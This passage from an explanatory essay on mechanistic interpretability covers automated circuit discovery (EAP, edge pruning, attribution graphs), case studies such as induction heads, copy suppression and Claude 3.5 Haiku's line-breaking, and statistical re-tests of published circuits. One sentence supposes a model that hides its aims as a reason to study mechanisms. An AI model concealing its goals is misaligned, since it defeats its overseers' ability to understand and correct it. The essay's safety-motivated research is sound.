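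EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) deals with this by averaging the gradient over m points on the way from the contrasting input to the original one:

score = (x_u − x_u′)ᵀ · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂x_v, taken at x_v′ + (k/m)(x_v − x_v′) for k = 1, …, m

With ten points in the example, the inputs are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other seven, so its average is 0.3 and the score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default method. A newer variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adapts to the model, which takes about twice as much computation.

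The savings are enormous. If a backward pass takes as much work as two forward passes, which is a common rule of thumb, the cost per prompt in forward passes is roughly this:

| Method | GPT-2 small | A model with Chinchilla's layout |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, one threshold | 32,491 | 40 million |
| EAP | 4 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, ten points | 32 | 32 |

Each pass through a larger model takes far more compute, but the number of passes EAP needs does not depend on the number of connections. On GPT-2 small, EAP takes about 8,000 times less compute than ACDC. ACDC would be infeasible on a model the size of Chinchilla.

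### Learning which connections to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each connection as if it were the only one to change. But a circuit is what remains after thousands of connections are removed, and the effects of removing them don't simply add up. For example, the backup heads in IOI matter much more once the Name Movers are disabled.

Learned masks take this into account. Researchers assign every connection a number m between 0 and 1, and let the receiver get the mixture

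m · x_u + (1 − m) · x_u′

When a connection's mask m is 1, the connection works normally, and when m is 0, it carries only what the contrasting prompt would have produced. Researchers freeze the model's weights and train all the masks together, using an objective that favours output close to the full model's and penalises every connection that stays open. They then round each mask to 0 or 1. When the masks apply to connections, this method is called edge pruning. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that other researchers have applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

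Haider and colleagues compared circuits from the two approaches on GPT-2. On IOI, the EAP circuit never preferred the right name, while the edge-pruning circuit did so 95% of the time. On greater-than, both scored 97%. Haider and colleagues were promoting their own method, and figures like these depend on how many connections each circuit keeps, so EAP's approximation may not be the only reason it failed on IOI.

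Methods that train masks are also somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist, according to Conmy and colleagues. They ran several search methods on a reset network, one that had lost the ability they were looking for. An older method that learns masks over heads and MLP layers still improved its score on this network, most clearly when it replaced activations with zeros.

Edge pruning needs a lot of memory too, because it has to store each component's output separately. Haider and colleagues put masks on whole components and single neurons instead of connections. This took 3 to 11 times less memory than earlier methods, which let them run it on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte graphics card. Their IOI circuit keeps half of GPT-2's MLP layers and still scores the right name above the wrong one 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues had left all the MLP layers running without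 identifying what they contribute, so this result helps locate the computation, though it doesn't explain what the surviving layers do.

### Replacing the MLP layers

Heads, MLP layers and neurons are hard to interpret whether a person or an algorithm selects them. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. Researchers can search over learned features instead, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, but this creates far more possible connections. Yin and colleagues handle this with regression. They record how active the features are on many inputs and look for a small set of earlier features that predicts each later one. The method needs neither patching nor gradients, and they have used it on models of up to 9 billion parameters. But one feature can predict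 another without causing it, and Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of dependencies and don't claim to measure individual effects.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's interpretability team rebuilt part of the model using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few features active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder replaces the computation between an MLP layer's input and output, so researchers can trace effects through it from one feature to the next.

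Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. With x(l) for the residual stream at layer l, a(l) for the activations of the features there and ŷ(l) for the imitation of the MLP output,

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

The transcoder learns the matrices E and D. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using many features. The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active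 on an average token.

Letting features write to several layers makes the explanations shorter. Ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, often produce long chains in which, for example, a "Copenhagen" feature in each layer activates another "Copenhagen" feature in the next. The cross-layer version collapses such a chain into its first step, and shortens the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, the shorter account is wrong about how the original model works if that model really does build up the idea of Copenhagen over several layers.

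To understand a model, researchers can study a replacement model, which uses the transcoder's output in place of the real MLP output at every layer. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. The team used only prompts for which the original predicted the next token correctly but without high confidence.

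### Computing an attribution graph

To close this gap, the team builds a corrected model for each prompt. It adds an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, and the node supplies the difference. It also copies the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt and holds them fixed. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly. Because it is built to do this, the match is not evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way.

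What freezing does achieve is to make the remaining computation almost entirely linear. If a feature s has activation a_s, and w_st is the weight with which it acts on a later feature t through all direct routes, its contribution to t is

A_st = a_s · w_st

and the contributions to t from all earlier nodes add up to t's input. Besides features, these nodes include the tokens of the prompt and the error nodes. There is no approximation here of the kind that EAP makes, because within this corrected model the effects really are straight lines, up to the threshold at which a feature switches on. One backward pass from t gives the contributions of all earlier nodes at once. Repeating this for every active feature and for the most likely outputs produces the attribution graph.

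Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections, so the team prunes it. It first takes the absolute values of the contributions and rescales them so that those into each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, each entry is the strength of a one-step path. A² holds the strengths of two-step paths, A³ of three-step paths, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

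B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The team keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections afterwards.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies these methods to Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

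They then tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital's name, as the graph predicts. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt.

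More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. But when they made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects diverged as they passed through more layers. In the case studies, researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer where the change has the most effect, which can confirm the outline of a mechanism without confirming its details.

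The best argument for using attribution graphs is that they can suggest mechanisms nobody had thought of. Casper said that coming up with hypotheses is the hard part of interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues agree, and give an example from their study of rhyme. They expected Haiku to write each line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. Instead, the graph contained features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model had begun the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

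In May 2025 Anthropic made the tools public and invited others to look for more circuits. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *circuit-tracer*. The software works on open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and people can also use it through a website without writing code. Michael Hanna, one of its two main developers, had earlier led the greater-than study.

### What the graphs leave out

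Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The figure of a quarter is a rough estimate by the people who built the method, who also chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying. Still, most circuit studies report less about their failures.

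The most serious gap comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. A graph can show what an attention head moves from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". An induction head supplies "Sally" because that name followed "Aunt" before, a mechanism researchers worked out years ago. The attribution graph only traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards in this case.

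The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation by hand revealed three features that respond to correct answers, but the rest of the explanation was guesswork.

IOI would probably be another such case, because the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and an attribution graph takes attention patterns as given. The graph would show "Mary" flowing to the output but not why it was "Mary" rather than "John". The IOI study left the MLP layers unexplained, so each approach leaves out roughly the half of the model that the other examines.

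Error nodes cause a different problem. They have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace anything back through them. When the team gave Haiku a request for malicious software with garbled spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't see where the model's refusal came from. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about unusual inputs like this.

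Graphs also contain only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", to discover this.

Work on attention has continued. Some researchers have added sparse autoencoders for the attention layers or the residual stream to the graphs. Makou and colleagues also describe ACC++, a 2026 method that follows information through a model in a single forward pass, without patching. It analyses the matrices that a head uses to match queries with keys, to address why the head attends where it does. Its developers used it to find a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, and the prompts fell into recurring families. So the gap in the 2025 graphs is probably not permanent,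 but with these methods people again have to interpret attention heads.

### The work that remains for people

Both kinds of automation still need someone to choose what to study, and most of the search methods also need pairs of prompts. Seth and colleagues say that building these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely to the standard tasks. Their toolkit can generate the second prompt of a pair from a template, and it includes two methods that don't need a second prompt. Attribution graphs need only one prompt, though the Batkin example shows that researchers sometimes build contrasts anyway.

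The search algorithms return a circuit without identifying what each component does, so someone also has to work that out. Researchers have more evidence for features than for attention heads, because they can look up the texts that activate a feature. But Ameisen and colleagues found that labels written by people were more reliable than those from their automatic system.

Researchers can also misinterpret features. In a study of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, the team thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They noticed the error because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. No such check exists for features such as those for refusing requests.

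Researchers then need to group the labelled features, because each is often narrower than the idea they have in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. So they group related features by hand, which they describe as laborious and likely to lose information. They tried several automatic methods, but none was good enough for every case. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that groups features by how they respond to related prompts. It did better than simple clustering, but on only two circuits, both about capital cities.

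A researcher has to decide which features to suppress or replace, how strongly and at which layers to do so, and what result would count against the explanation.

Circuit analysis takes much less time than it used to. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, though validation takes longer. Anthropic estimates a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. These figures exclude the considerable cost of training the transcoder, but researchers train it only once per model and can use it for many graphs. The complaint about labour is much weaker when a study takes a day instead of months.

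The software has taken over the search for the circuit, but the result is still a case study. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* consists of selected examples. For each one, the researchers chose a behaviour, drew a simplified diagram and designed experiments to test it. Lindsey and colleagues call the examples "existence proofs" and say they are a biased sample. Casper's objection to convenient tasks applies to them as much as to IOI.

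These studies are also narrower than the older ones in one respect. Wang and colleagues described what GPT-2 small does on fifteen sentence templates filled with many different names, whereas an attribution graph covers one output on one prompt. To show that Haiku generally reasons in two steps about capitals, someone would have to produce graphs for many prompts about capitals, work out which features correspond across graphs, and test whether the same intervention works on all the prompts.

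## The case for detailed studies

Defenders of detailed studies think researchers learn the most from the steps people still have to do by hand. These studies supply reference answers for automated methods, and defenders argue that they also reveal concepts nobody had set out to find and can still produce new findings about commercial models. Some add that stricter tests, and models trained to be easier to interpret, would make the results far more trustworthy than those of 2022.

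### Induction heads

Anthropic researchers found induction heads in 2021 while reverse-engineering transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. These models were small enough for the team to explain almost completely. Only the two-layer models had induction heads, because an induction head needs a previous token head in an earlier layer. In the sequence [A][B] … [A], the previous token head copies information about the first [A] to the position of [B]. The induction head uses that information to attend from the second [A] to [B], and predicts [B] as the next token.

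A circuit search for induction heads would have needed prompts and a metric. The natural prompts are random tokens that repeat in the same order, and few people would think of those before they had the mechanism in mind. The discoverers began with something vaguer, a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by an Anthropic team, replaced this with a definition that a computer can check. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and it raises the score of those tokens. Because close study had supplied this concept, the team could automate its measurements of 34 transformers over the course of training, with more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

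The researchers used these measurements to support a much larger claim. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They measured it by

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. Loss is a penalty for poor predictions, so a more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra text.

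"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" found that every model with more than one layer acquired most of its in-context learning ability during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Many things change at once in training, so the timing could have been a coincidence. The researchers therefore altered the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, and the jump in in-context learning shifted with them. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

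The evidence gets weaker as the models get larger. The team rates its case as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but only as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence from models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to predict artificial token sequences. With all induction heads ablated, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm. These results may not hold for ordinary text.

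Theorists also still study induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined how they form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and observed that only three of those dimensions matter for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

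Induction heads are among the most useful results in interpretability for other researchers, but they are an imperfect argument for studies like IOI. Researchers discovered them by studying whole models that were small enough to understand, and then recognised them in bigger models, rather than by picking a behaviour and tracing its circuit.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) is more closely connected to the IOI study. Wang and colleagues had found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right name, but could only guess why a model would have them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues investigated what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text.

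"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" found that head 10.7 mainly corrects other components for copying too readily. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it appeared earlier. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI prompt, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which also appeared earlier, so the head lowers its score too. "Mary" is the correct answer there, so the head appears to work against the task even though its correction is generally useful.

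The team first examined web text on which removing the head did the most damage. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the model had been about to repeat an earlier word, and the head attended to that word and suppressed it. They then looked for the mechanism in the weights, by computing

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E turns every token in the vocabulary into a vector, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer, W_OV is the transformation that the head applies to what it attends to, and W_U turns the result into logits. The product is a table of how attending to any one token changes the score of any other. Its diagonal contains each token's effect on its own score. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. In a similar calculation for the head's attention, a prediction of a token matched that token better than any other for 95.7% of tokens.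 Neither calculation needs prompts, so the results don't depend on a researcher's choice of examples. McDougall and colleagues warn that the attention calculation is idealised and does not fully capture how the head behaves.

To find out how much of the head this explains, they took away everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. If D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's predictions, then

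share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9%, meaning that the predictions moved only 23.1% as far from the original as when the team ablated the head's whole direct effect on the output. Restricting only the attention gave 95.2% and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so the unexplained part lies mostly in other things the head writes.

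This figure covers much more text than the 87% from the IOI study, which applies to fifteen sentence templates, but it covers much less of the model, only one head out of 144. It also doesn't account for exactly when the head acts or how strongly. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such a head. Wang and colleagues had suggested that negative heads prevent overconfidence, and head 10.7 does stand out for reducing overconfidence, but that could be a side effect.

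The finding also helps explain why ablating all three Name Movers in the IOI study hardly lowered the logit difference. Other heads compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Once the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, and the score for "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the Name Movers are copying it and more once the copying stops, though the team could not fully explain what controls them.

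Copy suppression also connects observations from other studies. It is a general mechanism, and the behavior that had seemed peculiar to IOI sentences about Mary and John is one instance of it. The Anthropic team had noticed heads that do the opposite of induction, lowering the score of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. McDougall and colleagues compared many heads in several families of models and found that those with the strongest effect of this kind on random tokens also tended to suppress copying most on IOI. Head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both measures.

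An automated search would not have got this far. ACDC often missed the negative heads, and when it did find them, it could only identify them as part of the IOI circuit. A researcher had to notice that they were odd and study them on other text. But automated tools can also lead to surprising findings, as when Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph and found that Haiku was planning its rhymes. Induction heads and copy suppression are also well-known successes, and nobody has counted the detailed studies that produced no new concept.

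### How Haiku knows when a line is full

Such things are easy to find in GPT-2 small, and a critic may reasonably ask whether close study still works on the models companies sell. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a year old, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

The researchers wanted to know how Haiku decides where to break a line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so models see a lot of such text in training. A model can't see that a line is full, as a person can, because it receives text as a list of token numbers that don't show how many characters each token has. Yet Haiku puts the breaks in the right places by the third line of a text, at every width the team tried from 15 to 150 characters. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the last line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs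 ten more with its space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line.

When the team averaged the model's residual stream activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, a bit like a spring, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Ten sparse features together cover the curve. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, for instance, and another at 45 to 65. A straight-line fit also predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so a less careful study might have stopped there and concluded that the model stores the count along one straight direction, with longer lines further out.

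Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or require enormous values at the far end. Giving every count its own dimension would be wasteful. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct and lets the model compare two counts by rotating one curve against another.

Haiku uses that rotation to detect the end of a line. It stores the width of the text on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. Attention heads that the team calls boundary heads rotate the two curves so that a count of i lines up with a width of i + ε, where ε is a small offset. Each head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. One head is not precise enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku therefore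 has several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

The last step is to check whether the next word fits. If r characters remain on the line and the word has w characters, it fits when r − w ≥ 0. Haiku represents r and w in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The team fitted such a boundary in three dimensions. On real text, it ranked an actual line end above some other position 91% of the time.

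They tested the account by intervening. Ablating the six dimensions that hold the count made Haiku's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. They also changed the count the model was working with, using

new activation = old activation − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ(c) is the average activation at a count of c. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to change where Haiku broke the line.

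The most persuasive test is what the researchers call a visual illusion. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes, and predicted that putting it into ordinary prose would confuse the count. It did. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly code symbols, were much more disruptive, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. A short explanation therefore correctly predicted the effect of an unusual input, though Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such explanations reveal much about those inputs.

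People and tools both contributed. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and patching, partly to see whether they needed features at all. This worked poorly because they had not thought to separate the width of the text from the length of the current line, did not expect the width to be stored only at line breaks, and started with probes that assumed a straight line. They then used an attribution graph to find which quantities the model was tracking, and an extension of the method pointed to the features that drive the boundary heads' attention.

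The features were also confusing. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the team could tell them apart only after building artificial texts of known width. The researchers then worked out the geometry themselves by averaging activations, training new probes and examining the heads' weights. They say this approach takes a lot of researcher time and works only for quantities that someone can name and measure. For the parts that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", they relied on features alone. They also did not find out how Haiku determines the line width when the earlier lines differ in length.

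T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found curves similar to Haiku's in most of the open models it examined, though in later layers. GPT-2 was the exception, and it is also bad at predicting line breaks. Even its largest version got under 20% right, compared with 64% for the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech did not test whether these models use the curves.

The study therefore supports doing detailed work with feature tools rather than without them. Gurnee and colleagues call for more deep case studies like this one, and advise choosing tasks that are common in training and that models do well. This still favors convenient tasks, although models at least learn line breaking without a researcher's help.

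### Stricter tests and sparser models

The IOI circuit failed the study's own completeness test and left out the MLP layers. Another response to these weaknesses is to raise the standard for circuit studies. People who still hope for a complete understanding of neural networks think both the tests and the models can improve.

They give two reasons for the ambition. First, two explanations of a model's behaviour may predict the same outputs, which is most worrying if one of them is that the model is hiding its aims. Knowing the mechanism could show which explanation is right. Second, a safety method is more likely to work on future models if researchers know why it works on present ones. They also think progress towards the goal can be measured, because researchers can keep making stricter tests of whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every current technique would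 score zero on the hardest tests proposed so far. One obstacle is social, since a circuit that passes a hard test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easy test, so researchers get little credit for the extra rigour.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) put some of this into practice at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

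The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks over the model's nodes to find the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The nodes are much finer than attention heads and include single neurons and single channels within a head. Every nonzero weight between two nodes counts as a connection. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

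The ablation was also stricter. The averages that Wang and colleagues used still contain whatever IOI-style prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit didn't have to supply that information. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the training data, so their circuit did. They also deleted only the circuit and left everything else in place, and performance collapsed.

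The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, not counting MLP layers. This comparison is only rough because the models and tasks differ.

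A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 50 tokens they give only 0.04, so the model should fail on long lists. It does fail on them, even with nothing deleted from the model, and dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. This result is encouraging because the explanation came from an unusual model and led to a correct prediction about ordinary ones.

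Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day for each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They chose those three because they looked simple, but the results were still uneven. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They also acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of whether an explanation is right.

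More recent work studies individual weights rather than whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable function on their own, far more than in dense models.

The main drawback is that these are new models built to be interpretable, so explaining one does not explain GPT-2 or Haiku. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier, and have so far struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

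Gao and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to build a series of readable models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, and learn which patterns to look for in larger ones. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

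### Can anyone fully understand a model?

Critics doubt that complete understanding is a realistic goal, however good the tests become, because a language model captures more of the world's detail than anyone can keep in mind. Supporters could ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might overturn it, which again means examining all the detail. Supporters could instead settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of simpler methods. Critics reply that self-repair and negative heads make even this hard in practice. Google DeepMind also cites self-repair as one reason complete reverse-engineering still looks far off, since it prevents researchers from getting clean results when they intervene on a model. Critics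 add that a programme that aims only for greater reliability has become hard to distinguish from the pragmatic research it was meant to surpass.

The objection about detail seems right to me as a claim about large models, and neither induction heads nor sparse circuits answer it.

Experiments can test the practical point about self-repair. McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of self-repair on the IOI task to a mechanism they understood. Most of it remained unexplained, but the result shows that researchers can study self-repair even though it complicates their work. In the sparse models, deleting a small circuit ruined performance, so no backup took over on those simple tasks.

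Someone can also accept the whole objection and still support this research, because close study may produce new tools and its lessons may apply to systems quite unlike today's.

### Research without a theory of impact

Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to start from a goal that would clearly help with AGI. Richard, a commenter on the team's post, objected that this approach leads people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He later named mechanistic interpretability as one of roughly two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

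The team had anticipated this objection in an appendix to the post. They grant that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but argue that the field already has too much of it. They add that the difficult part is knowing which ideas are great, not persevering with them.

The team's cautionary example is its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much a better score mattered. It learned more from practical tests, such as checking whether classifiers built on these features performed better on unfamiliar data. Mostly, they did not.

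Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how to choose projects, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. Another commenter told Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Neither Richard nor the commenter offered a count, and DeepMind's belief that too much research is driven by curiosity is also an impression.

In practice the two sides may want similar things from a detailed study. DeepMind is happy for researchers to pick a hard problem, try one approach for two weeks and switch to another if it fails. Gurnee and colleagues did much the same when they turned to features after probing and patching failed. DeepMind also wants researchers to explain how their findings would help make AGI safe, and Gurnee and colleagues would find this harder to do for a study of where Haiku breaks lines.

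## Are published circuits accurate for the task they describe?

Detailed studies can supply concepts and reference answers only if their circuits accurately describe what the model does, at least on the researchers' own prompts. Two teams re-tested the standard circuits in 2024, and others have done so since.

### Six circuits under statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, start from three properties of an ideal circuit. It performs the task as well as the full model, the model can't do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary connections. They turned each property into a statistical test:

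- The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on every prompt. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. A circuit fails if its share of wins is reliably outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- The independence test ablates the circuit and scores what remains. If the circuit did all the work, these scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
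- The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit, removes one of the added connections at a time, and records how much the score changes. This shows how much difference a useless connection makes. A circuit fails if any of its own connections does not clearly stand out from these.

The team tested six circuits. Two were controls from Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit. The others were IOI, greater-than, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit, which a four-layer model uses to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

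| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Same scores as the model |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

The docstring circuit's one passing result is doubtful because an appendix to the same paper reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections can be distinguished from random ones.

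Some of these failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test counts wins regardless of size, so a circuit that reproduced 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would lose every comparison and fail. The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than connections, and about a fifth of the IOI connections, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of the surplus in IOI is probably deliberate, since Wang and colleagues included backup heads that matter only once the Name Movers are removed.

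The circuits did better in comparisons with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four natural circuits, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating the same number of connections elsewhere in the model. So the researchers had found connections that matter for these tasks, but neither of the two GPT-2 circuits is a clean, complete mechanism.

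### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% that people quote for IOI comes from one particular test procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in designing such a test, including what to ablate, at which token positions, and what to replace it with. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

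They then varied the ablation choices for IOI. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit with averages, and had distinguished between token positions. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Using values from a single contrasting prompt instead of averages, called resample ablation, lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

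The published circuit specifies connections and token positions, so the test that best matches it ablates connections at those positions. In that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The parts that Wang and colleagues left out must therefore, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the right name.

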